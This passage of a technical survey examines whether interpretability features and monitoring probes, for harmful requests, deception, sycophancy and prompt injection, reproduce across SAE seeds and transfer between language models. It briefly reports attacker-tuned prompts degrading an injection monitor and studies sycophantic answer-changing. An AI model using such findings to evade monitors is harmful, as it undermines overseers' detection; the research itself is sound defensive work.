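Peng and colleagues argue that all this is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atomic. Their uniqueness theorem from the previous section assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K features out of M. It also assumes that the inputs are varied enough for every set of K features to occur together on some of them, with widely varying weights. The second assumption can't hold literally, since some features exclude each other and others always occur together. *How Optimality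 Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) suggests that such dependence matters in practice, because sparse dictionaries keep features stable when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. A bomb-request feature fails this condition, because it can't be active when the harmful-request feature is off.

Real SAEs also have too few entries and reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle deals with this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m entries recovers feature i if

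pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. A growing dictionary should therefore pick up features roughly from the most common to the rarest, and keep the ones it already has. The proof requires the dictionary's error to be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that each feature is active reasonably often without any given other one, and that the weights are well spread. A further theorem allows for general and specific features that occur together. The guarantee is modest. If the shares fall with the square of a feature's rank, it covers on the order of √m features, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 before the constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

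Peng and colleagues ran their tests on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of features persisted across dictionary sizes, as reported in the previous section, which fits the recovery principle. Dictionaries trained on different text collections also shared 26–59% of their directions, counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. At most 15% matched for the baseline, principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. They also saw splitting reverse. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents per text, so an overly strict sparsity limit may cause much of the splitting.

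Even with these results, the instability that Paulo and Belrose found still needs an explanation. When Peng and colleagues changed only the seed, 92% of entries matched in dictionaries of 512 entries, 87% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. The number of matched entries still rose from 470 to 17,856, so larger dictionaries contain more reproducible features but also a larger proportion of irreproducible ones. The theory predicts the increase in reproducible features but doesn't establish what the unmatched entries are. They could be real features too rare to recover at that dictionary size, mixtures of several features, or products of training that stopped at one of many local optima, which is Paulo and Belrose's explanation.

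This gap matters for safety because features for deception or bomb-making are probably rare in ordinary text, and both Peng and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarer features reappear less often. Peng and colleagues also haven't tested the theory on the residual stream of a chat model, where researchers usually look for refusal and deception. An average of 70% is therefore weak evidence that a particular deception latent will reappear. A team that relies on such a latent has to retrain the SAE with several seeds and check whether the latent comes back.

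### How reliability limits agreement between models

Unreliable extraction makes two models look less alike than they are. Suppose a researcher scores the same texts with a probe in each model. Each score consists of the value she would get by averaging over many repeated extractions, plus noise from this particular one. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability, ρ, as the share of the scores' variance across texts that comes from the first part. Independent noise leaves the covariance between the two models' scores unchanged on average but increases the variance of each, so

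observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

If reliability is 0.9 in one model and 0.8 in the other, the expected correlation is only √0.72, or about 0.85, even when both models represent the property identically. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.60 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of about 0.71. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this kind of ceiling to compare human ratings of images with neural networks' predictions.

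To estimate ρ, the researcher can extract the probe separately from two halves of her data and correlate the two sets of scores. A probe from half the data is noisier than one from all of it, so she can correct the correlation r between halves with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.80 to 0.89. The formula fits well for a mean difference, because the full direction is the average of the two half-data directions, but it is only an approximation for a logistic probe.

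The reliability estimate depends on what the researcher varies between extractions. With probes like Noël's, it would be near 1 if she used new texts each time, but much lower if she used new prompts. Li and Ni propose treating variation from any interchangeable choice as noise unless researchers specify that choice when they report the result. By this rule, a claim about "the evaluation-awareness direction" must account for variation between prompts, unless it is limited to the direction from one quoted pair of prompts.

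The correction breaks down when a reliability is close to zero, because it divides by a tiny and uncertain number. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a network to learn, separately for 100 classes of image. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes and reached 24,000 in one. They prove that its expected squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In a simulation with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation to 0.048.

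Errors shared by both probes are harder to notice. The formula assumes that the noise in A is independent of the noise in B, but researchers usually use the same contrast set for both. If the harmful requests in that set are longer than the harmless ones, both probes partly measure length. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further. Writing a separate contrast set for each model reduces this risk.

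The estimated ceiling can also be wrong. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that common methods underestimate the ceiling for brain recordings in various settings. Dividing by too low a ceiling exaggerates the agreement. The paper also cites the frequent mistake of treating the split-half reliability as the highest possible correlation. If the reliability is 0.8, a perfect, noise-free predictor could explain at most 80% of the variance, so the highest possible correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89.

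Even a sound correction describes hypothetical probes averaged over infinitely many extractions. A monitor runs on one noisy extraction, so its operator should plan around the uncorrected 0.60.

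## Relating two models' activation spaces

A researcher can't directly compare harmfulness directions from two models, even if each direction is reliable, because the models don't share coordinates. But she can run the same set of anchor texts through both models and use the resulting pairs of activations to work out how the two spaces relate. Some methods reduce the relation to one similarity score for the whole space. Others produce a map that carries individual directions from one model to the other, and only these methods are much use for a claim about a single feature.

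### Scores for whole spaces

Let X be a matrix in which each row is model A's activation for one anchor text, and let Y be the corresponding matrix for model B. We first subtract each column's average so that only differences between texts remain.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) and SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues applied to the directions of latents, also work on activations. RSA compares the distances between texts' activations in one model with those in the other. SVCCA is a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs a weighted sum of one model's coordinates with a weighted sum of the other's so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. Each further pair must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If each model has at least as many coordinates as there are texts, CCA finds perfect correlations even between unrelated activations. SVCCA avoids this by first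 reducing each space to its main directions of variation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the third common score. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. XᵀY measures how each coordinate of A varies with each coordinate of B, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note, rotating either space or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged. This makes it suitable for models with different coordinates.

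However, a high score is weak evidence that the models share any particular feature. Suppose that each model's activations consist of 100 uncorrelated components with a variance of 1. The models share 99 of these components, but the hundredth, the safety feature, is unrelated between them. Up to a common factor, CKA's numerator is 99 and its denominator is √100 × √100, so CKA is 99/100 = 0.99. The average CCA correlation is also 0.99.

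Unequal variances make this worse, because CKA weights each component by the square of its variance. If one component has a variance of 100, the other 99 each have a variance of 1, and the models share only the large one, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99 again, although 99 of the 100 components are unrelated. Real activations can be close to this case. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with language models, three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA weight.

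Scores on activations can also change when a model's behaviour does not. Picozzi (2026) describes this weakness in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Stretching a layer's activations unevenly and undoing the stretch before the next computation changes the distances between activations, and therefore the scores, but leaves the model's behaviour the same. Picozzi therefore compared models by how far apart their next-token predictions are for each pair of texts. Across ten models, the rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88, against 0.62 for activations from the middle layers. However, comparing outputs is not enough for a safety team, which often wants to find what a model represents but does not show, such as the recognition that it is being tested.

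Whole-space scores are still useful for preliminary choices. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used one such score, SVCCA, to choose which layer of one model to pair with a given layer of another.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Many of the published scores come from a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever the type of data. If so, safety features should become easier to match as models improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates this into several claims, including that models share some structure, that the shared structure is growing, and that it represents the world accurately. Comparing features between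 language models requires only the first claim.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions. For each one, they found the ten nearest neighbours among the images according to a vision model, and the ten nearest among the captions according to a language model. The two sets overlapped more when the language model was stronger.

Koepke and colleagues object that in such a small collection, two models may share neighbours only because nothing closer is available. With a collection of 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of the same type, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 35–62%. The vision–language overlap held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, so these models seem to share broad categories but not the arrangement within them. The trend with model strength also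 levelled off when Koepke and colleagues measured strength by reasoning and knowledge tests and included newer language models.

The original result could also be due to chance. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size. Correcting for this largely removes the evidence of convergence from global scores such as CKA, but the overlap of near neighbours remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and also found weaker agreement on exact distances than on relations between items.

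*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) supports the hypothesis for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that two such networks, trained on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both kinds depict the same world and the paired views relate the same states of it. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which may be why they align only partly with vision models. A text network trained to predict representations, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

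Comparisons between two language models are less affected by this dispute. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same category, and the models' rankings of caption similarity correlated at 0.94–0.98. This is encouraging, but the result again describes the whole space and comes from descriptions of ordinary objects, so two models could reach 0.98 on these captions without sharing a deception feature.

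### Maps fitted on anchor texts

To carry a direction from model A to model B, a researcher fits a matrix M and an offset b so that, for the anchor texts,

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. The methods differ in which matrices they allow.

A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves all lengths and angles. The singular value decomposition factors YᵀX into UΣVᵀ, where U and V rotate or reflect and Σ stretches. Leaving out Σ gives the best-fitting rotation or reflection, M = UVᵀ. If the models have different widths, the same calculation gives a map that preserves lengths and angles within a subspace. For the two-number models in the first section, it recovers the quarter turn exactly if the anchor texts vary in both coordinates.

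Ridge regression allows any matrix and minimises the squared error on the anchors plus a penalty, of strength λ, on large entries:

M = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

The ridge penalty shrinks the map most in directions where the anchors vary least. Along a principal direction in which the anchors' squared values sum to s², it multiplies the unpenalised map by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, the map keeps 99% of its size along a direction with s² = 99 and half along a direction with s² = 1.

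Relative representations need no map. One replaces each activation with the list of its similarities to the activations of the N anchor texts:

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_N))

In both models, the tenth number in a text's list is its cosine similarity to the tenth anchor text, so a probe trained on model A's lists can also be used on model B's. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the cosines, but shifting it or stretching it unevenly does. Bakker and Louizos used a version of this method that combines angles from all layers.

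Model stitching tests a map between two models' activation spaces by running a text through the first layers of model A, mapping the activations into model B and using B's remaining layers to predict the next token. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family. They fitted a linear map with an offset in each direction and trained the two maps with a penalty for failing to undo each other. When GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.08, close to the 3.07 of the small model alone and above the 2.77 of the medium one. When Gemma 2 2B fed into Gemma 2 9B, it was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

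A low error after stitching shows that B's later layers can use the mapped activations. But the error is an average over ordinary web text, where requests for help with bombs are rare, so it would hardly change even if the map lost almost all of the harmfulness feature.

### Separate rules for steering directions and probes

Multiplying a direction from A by the map M is correct for steering vectors but usually wrong for probes, as Sadeghi and Becker, and Chen and colleagues, both show.

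Steering adds a vector δ to the activation. The mapped activation then changes from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b, which is a difference of Mδ. The offset cancels, and the steering rule is

δ_B = M δ

A probe w has to give B's activations the scores that it would give A's. This requires translating B's activations back into A's space with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives

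w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The last term is a constant, which only moves the threshold. A probe therefore goes through the transpose of the reverse map:

w_B = Nᵀ w

Suppose model B's activation space is model A's with the first coordinate doubled. Then M = diag(2, 1) maps steering vectors from A to B, and N = diag(0.5, 1) maps probes. The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) as a steering vector and (0.5, 1) as a probe. The cosine similarity between these is 0.8, although both come from the same direction in A.

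Transferring a probe by the wrong rule can make it score two texts differently when the original probe scored them the same. A's probe (1, 1) gives the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) a score of 7. In B these activations are (6, 4) and (8, 3). The correctly transferred probe still gives both a score of 7, but the probe from the wrong rule, (2, 1), gives them 16 and 19, so one text looks more harmful than the other. If the first coordinate were stretched tenfold instead of doubled, the cosine between the correctly and incorrectly transferred probes would fall to 0.2.

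The two rules agree for an exact rotation M, because its reverse is Mᵀ and transposing that gives M again. This argument fails for ridge maps, because the reverse map is fitted by a separate regression and is not the inverse of the forward map. Anyone who compares a transferred direction with B's own should therefore compare probes with probes and steering vectors with steering vectors.

An SAE latent has both kinds of direction. Its encoder direction reads activations, so it follows the probe rule, and its decoder direction writes them, so it follows the steering rule. Chen and colleagues used these rules to transfer whole SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one. Without further training, the transferred SAEs reconstructed the larger model's activations worse than SAEs trained on that model, partly because the transferred latents can span no more dimensions than the smaller model's activation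 space has.

### Why better anchor fit did not improve transfer

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested how well these maps transfer monitoring probes between models. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), which gives 30 pairs counting each direction separately. In each model, they took the activation at the prompt's last token, at 60% depth. They fitted the maps on 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then transferred probes for four properties.

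The results below are for mean-difference probes and Procrustes maps on the first 12 pairs. The last column gives the cosine between the transferred direction and B's own direction. Alpman and Altun corrected this cosine for within-model reliability and for the part of the space that the anchors don't cover.

| Property (test set) | AUROC, B's own probe | AUROC, transferred probe | Above-chance performance kept | Corrected cosine |
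|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.63 |
| Unsafe, or only sounds unsafe (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.51 |
| Hard maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.21 |
| True statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.37 |

For the first three properties, the transferred probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance performance. These properties depend only on the prompt. A request is equally harmful whichever model receives it, so A's labels are also correct for B. Truth also depends only on the text, but its probe lost more performance. On the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo, the four probes kept 87–99%.

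The cosines are much lower than the transfer scores, even after correcting for noise. Without the correction, the maths direction had a cosine of only about 0.13 with B's own direction but still kept about 95% of the performance. This is possible because a transferred probe only has to separate the same two groups of texts, and many directions will do that if hard and easy problems differ in many related ways. Successful probe transfer is therefore evidence that both models represent the property in an accessible form, but much weaker evidence that they use corresponding directions.

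Logistic probes transferred less well than the plain mean difference. On XSTest, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the transferred mean difference caught 81% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% for the receiving model's own mean difference. The transferred logistic probe caught 51%, compared with about 80% for the receiving model's own probe. Alpman and Altun found that directions with high variance within a class correspond much better between models than directions with low variance. Correcting for within-class scatter gives more weight to the low-variance directions, which can improve a probe on the model it was trained on but make it less accurate on another model.

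They also compared Procrustes with more flexible maps on all 30 pairs. Anchor cosine measures how well a map predicts the activations of anchor texts held out from fitting, and AUROC covers the four properties together.

| Map | Anchor cosine, 600 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | Anchor cosine, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
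| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |
| Procrustes plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |

Every alternative to Procrustes fitted the anchors better but transferred probes worse. The pattern remained with 33 times as many anchors, so too few anchors can't be the whole explanation. Procrustes' inability to rescale doesn't fully explain it either, because adding one overall scaling factor closed only 41–45% of the gap in explained variance on the anchors, and a common factor can't affect AUROC.

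Ridge did worse because it shrank directions in which the anchors varied little. About 97% of the variance of the anchors, 20,000 SQuAD sentences, was in a quarter of the directions. Preserving the other directions does little to reduce a map's error on these sentences, and ridge kept 88% of the size of the top quarter of directions but only 12% of the bottom quarter. Yet about 20% of the squared length of the models' own TruthfulQA probes, and 40% for MATH-500, lay outside the top quarter, so ridge shrank those parts of the probes. Its transferred directions had an average cosine of 0.09 with B's own, compared with 0.43 for Procrustes, which preserves equally all the directions it maps.

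Changing the kind of anchor text helped more than adding SQuAD sentences on one difficult test, in which probes had to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) from an unfamiliar dataset. Using 600 texts from prose, code, dialogue and ten non-English languages raised the mean-difference probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89, while using 5,000 SQuAD sentences raised it to 0.85. Unlabelled texts from the same domains as the tests raised the four-property AUROC from 0.878 to 0.902.

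Relative representations did worse in Alpman and Altun's study. Their reimplementation of Bakker and Louizos's method, using logistic probes, kept only 52% of above-chance performance, compared with the 85% that Bakker and Louizos reported. The probes worked well within each model, so a coding error seems unlikely to explain the difference. The two papers used different test data, which may explain it because the method is sensitive to shifts between anchor texts and test texts. A retention figure from one set of tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

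Alpman and Altun's results also bear on whether transfer is transitive. They transferred probes from model A to model B and then to model C, using different anchors for each step. The median chain kept 96–99.9% of the performance of direct transfer from A to C, depending on the task, and the worst chain kept 47%.

For practical monitoring, the paper recommends training a new probe on the target model whenever the original labelled texts are available. A transferred probe was as useful as about 4 to 57 labelled examples from the target model. On the three tasks with a clear remaining gap, averaging probes transferred from several model families closed 38–46% of it. Transfer is most useful when the labelled texts are private or no longer exist. Even then, the transferred probe needs testing under attack, since prompts an attacker had adjusted over 20 attempts reduced AUROC on an injection test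 from 0.99 to 0.95.

### When the models themselves disagree

To transfer a sycophancy probe, Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user's stated view. The label depends on the model's behaviour as well as the prompt, so the same prompt can be positive for model A and negative for model B. No map between their activation spaces can resolve this disagreement. On average, AUROC fell from 0.82 for the model's own logistic probe to 0.62 for the transferred one, and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the mean-difference probe.

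They separated the causes by scoring A's probe in three ways:

1. on A's activations, with A's labels
2. on A's activations, with B's labels
3. on B's activations after mapping, with B's labels

The drop from the first score to the second measures label disagreement, since only the labels change. The drop from the second to the third measures direction loss, since only the activations change. For the mean difference, the three scores were 0.781, 0.758 and 0.707, so label disagreement caused 0.023 (31%) of the total drop and direction loss caused 0.051 (69%). For the logistic probe, label disagreement caused 64% of the drop and direction loss 36%.

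The proportions depend heavily on the prompts. On a subset where the user's view ran against the answer for both models, the two models' labels agreed only 70% of the time. Label disagreement explained 98% of the drop for the mean difference on this subset, and the direction transferred almost without loss. For the logistic probe, label disagreement and direction loss each explained about half of the drop. These figures come from 12 pairs of models and only 32 underlying claims, and the uncertainty is large. For the mean difference on the full set of prompts, the interval for label disagreement includes zero, and the interval for direction loss barely excludes it.

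The method of separating the two causes is more useful than the exact percentages. A sycophancy probe transferred from model A to model B may correctly detect the conditions under which A gives in, while B gives in under different ones. A low AUROC on B's labels would then suggest that B lacks the feature, when the models actually differ in behaviour. The same could happen with deception probes whenever the labels come from each model's behaviour.

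### Testing the random-rotation result

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose activations have 512 coordinates. The versions differ only in their random seeds. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others. Its explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces, was negative at most layers, which is worse than guessing the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation, explained variance rose to 0.85–0.99. McCann draws the especially strong conclusion that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation.

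However, McCann also reports that the SAEs' decoder directions matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93. The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the models' activation spaces differ by a random rotation, a direction from one should resemble the other's directions only by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√512, or 0.044. The best of 16,000 such cosines is about four times that, just under 0.2, which is far below 0.9. The smaller of McCann's two dictionary sizes would give an even lower value.

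A match above 0.9 would be surprising even between two SAEs for the same model. When Paulo and Belrose retrained an SAE for a small Pythia model from a different seed, fewer than half of its latents reappeared, even at the looser threshold of 0.7. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise found that separately trained SAEs preserve the geometry their features form together, but not the individual features.

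A possible explanation is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same random weights, though the paper doesn't report their seeds. Latents that never activate get little or no training signal, and Chen and colleagues found that they stay close to their initial directions. McCann used only 256 sequences of 256 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs, so even active latents may not have moved far. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights would then match regardless of what the models had learned. This conjecture does not obviously explain why the share of matching latents fell from 99% to 62% at the last layer. An easy test is to repeat the match after the rotation. The cosines should then be high if the models' features correspond, but should drop to about 0.2 if the match comes from shared starting weights.

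The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random is also weaker than it looks. McCann shows that its distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, averages 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation, and that its eigenvalues are spread as evenly as those of random rotations. But shifting every coordinate one place along and moving the last to the front also gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues, and that shift is not random. McCann separately rules out that R is such a reordering of coordinates. The tests support the conclusion that the models' coordinates have no detectable relation, which is enough to make raw cosines useless.

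Good reconstruction after rotation also does not show that the features are the same. On a toy model trained to match brackets, McCann fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and it reconstructed 94–98% of the variance. The SAE therefore needs little more than the right mean and covariance, which the rotation supplies. Comparing the activations of individual latents is a stricter test. When McCann applied one SAE to two Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two models rose from almost zero before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of latents reached a correlation of 0.5. This is evidence of shared structure, but it falls well short of showing a universal dictionary.

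In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that the account would be false if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between models with more than 10 billion parameters. This test is easy to pass, since almost any map fitted to the data should beat using none. An SAE for the final Pythia model failed on an early checkpoint of the same model, and a rotation raised its explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. McCann rightly treats this result as the least certain, because it comes from one layer of one training run. If this result holds more widely, even models from the same lineage need a map when a lot of training separates them.

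### Too few anchor texts

The activations in Alpman and Altun's models have between 2,560 and 4,096 coordinates, but most of their maps used 600 anchors. After centring, 600 anchors vary in at most 599 dimensions, so the anchor pairs contain no information about how A's remaining dimensions correspond to B's. Their Procrustes map sends these dimensions to zero, and other implementations map them arbitrarily.

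The two-number models from the first section show why two anchors can be too few. If the only anchors are the average harmful and harmless activations, they are (5, 1) and (1, 1) in model A and (−1, 5) and (−1, 1) in model B. We can tell from these that A's first coordinate corresponds to B's second. But both anchors have the same second coordinate in A, so a rotation and a reflection fit equally well, and a direction along that coordinate could be mapped to B with the wrong sign.

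This matters less when the feature lies in the dimensions that the anchors cover. Alpman and Altun estimate that the missing dimensions lowered the highest possible cosine by 10.5% for harmful requests and 30.4% for hard maths problems. With 20,000 anchors, the average cosine between transferred and native directions rose from 0.28 to 0.43, though AUROC rose by only about 0.01. A small anchor set may therefore be good enough for a monitor but still badly understate how similar two directions are. Before transferring a direction, a researcher can calculate what share of its squared length lies in the anchors' span. If the share is small, a failed transfer is no evidence that the feature is missing from B.

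Small anchor sets can also make unrelated models look similar. When A has at least as many coordinates as there are anchors, linear regression without a penalty can usually fit the anchors perfectly, even if B's texts are shuffled so that every pair is wrong. Researchers should therefore measure the fit on anchors that were not used to fit the map, and use shuffled pairs as a baseline.

Adding texts about the feature itself fixes the coverage but can also produce the match that a researcher is trying to test for. If the only anchors are one harmful and one harmless request, a Procrustes map will always send the difference between their activations in model A to the corresponding difference in model B, whatever those differences represent. Thousands of other anchors weaken this effect but don't eliminate it. An engineer who only wants a working monitor should include texts from its domain.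 A researcher who wants to claim that two models share a harmfulness feature should fit the map on varied texts that leave out the harmful–harmless contrast, and keep that contrast for the test.

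## Matching dictionary features and learning shared dictionaries

Researchers can compare SAE latents across models without estimating a map between activation spaces, because every latent has an activation on every text. Two latents correspond if they are active on the same texts to the same degree, whatever coordinates their models use. Researchers can train a dictionary for each model and then pair up the latents, but this tends to miss features that the models share. They can also train a single dictionary for all the models, which can make features look more widely shared than they are.

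### Pairing latents after training

The activations must come from the same piece of text, which is difficult when two models split text into tokens differently. For example, one model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, stepped through both token sequences in parallel. Where the tokens differed, they extended the shorter stretch of text until both matched. Ognev and colleagues extended this method to four models and used each model's activation at the last token of the stretch, because by then the model has processed all of it. On educational web text, 93% of stretches were a single token in every model. The method rarely failed, but the failures involved scripts such as Khmer and very long numbers,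 so a test set with harmful requests in unusual scripts or encodings needs to be checked separately.

The next step is to correlate every latent in model A with every latent in model B across all the aligned positions. Ognev and colleagues include positions where only one of the two latents is active, because these are real disagreements. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, this produces 268 million correlations. There are several rules for turning them into pairs, and they can give different answers. Suppose that each dictionary has two relevant latents, with these correlations:

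| | B1: explosives | B2: mining and demolition |
|---|---|---|
| A1: explosives | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A2: requests to build a bomb | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the rules work as follows:

- Best match pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that correlates with it most. Both A1 and A2 go to B1.
- Reciprocal best match keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match, which leaves A1 with B1. Biologists use a similar rule to match cell types.
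- Greedy one-to-one assignment takes the strongest pair first, then the strongest pair among the latents that remain. It also stops at A1 with B1, because the remaining pair correlates at only 0.20.
- Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above the threshold. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.
- Exclusive matching keeps a pair only if neither latent has any other partner above the threshold. It finds no pairs here.

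Maximum matching is useful for measuring how much two dictionaries have in common, but it is a poor way to find the counterpart of a particular latent. In this example, it leaves out the best pair in order to match more latents overall. Reciprocal best match is safer for a claim about a single safety feature. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it is the most conservative of the three rules the paper considers. In the example, reciprocal best match leaves the bomb-request latent unmatched, which is correct if B has only one latent for everything to do with explosives. A larger dictionary for B might contain a separate latent for bomb requests.

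### What matching has found

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a small Pythia transformer with a Mamba model of similar size, which uses a running memory instead of attention. They matched each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent that correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. The same search gave 0.76 for a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The best match for a latent in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers was usually around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

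Simple latents tend to match across models more closely than complex ones, which matters for safety. When Wang and colleagues inspected the pairs, those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple latents that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Most latents for more complex properties had best-match correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such latents may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly. Refusal and deception are complex properties, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 could reject good matches for them while accepting matches between punctuation latents. A fairer test compares each latent's best correlation in the other model with its best correlation in a second seed of its own model. On this measure, 90% of Pythia latents had a best correlation in Mamba between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than their best correlation in the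 other Pythia.

Lan and colleagues (also 2024) used matched latents to study relations between features. Before computing the SVCCA and RSA scores reported earlier, they dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding and kept only those that shared a keyword among their top five tokens. They also scored groups of latents about a single subject. For two Pythia models, 24 pairs about emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same latents were shuffled. For two Gemma models, 21 pairs about countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Shuffled pairs score higher in small groups. In the Pythia comparison, they averaged only 0.05 for 228 pairs about time. A score for a handful of deception latents should therefore be compared with scores for shuffled groups of the same size.

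Matches are weaker between models with less in common. Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from different developers. The median best match between models was about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. Wang and colleagues' figure is higher, probably in part because Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text collection and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues also searched every layer, while Ognev and colleagues used one layer per model.

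The largest comparison is in an appendix by Peng and colleagues. They matched SAEs of equal size for two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, on 89.2 million shared texts. Each model produces one vector per text, so the comparison doesn't require aligning tokens. They applied maximum matching with correlation thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They plot the counts as curves without giving exact numbers. As the dictionaries grew, the number of matched pairs rose but the matched share generally fell. The counts are lower bounds because an approximate search first narrowed each latent's candidates to 32 in each direction.

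Their example pairs show the same pattern as Wang and colleagues' results. Latents for Eurovision entries correlate at 0.87 and latents for butter at 0.79, but two latents for whether an algebraic step preserves an equation's solutions correlate at only 0.36. Peng and colleagues suggest that both models might be different projections of one set of features of the world rather than of either model. The rising number of matches fits this idea, but it would also fit two models that share many common topics and little else.

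### How a large search inflates the best match

The best match among many candidates can have a high correlation by chance, especially if the latents are rarely active. Lan and colleagues' Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Suppose every latent were active on just two of those tokens, picked at random, and equally strongly on both. Two latents that shared one token would then have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of this is only about 4 in 22,500 for any given pair, but each latent has 16,384 candidates, so it would have about three such matches on average and a 95% chance of at least one. Most latents are active more often than this, but those for dangerous requests may not be.

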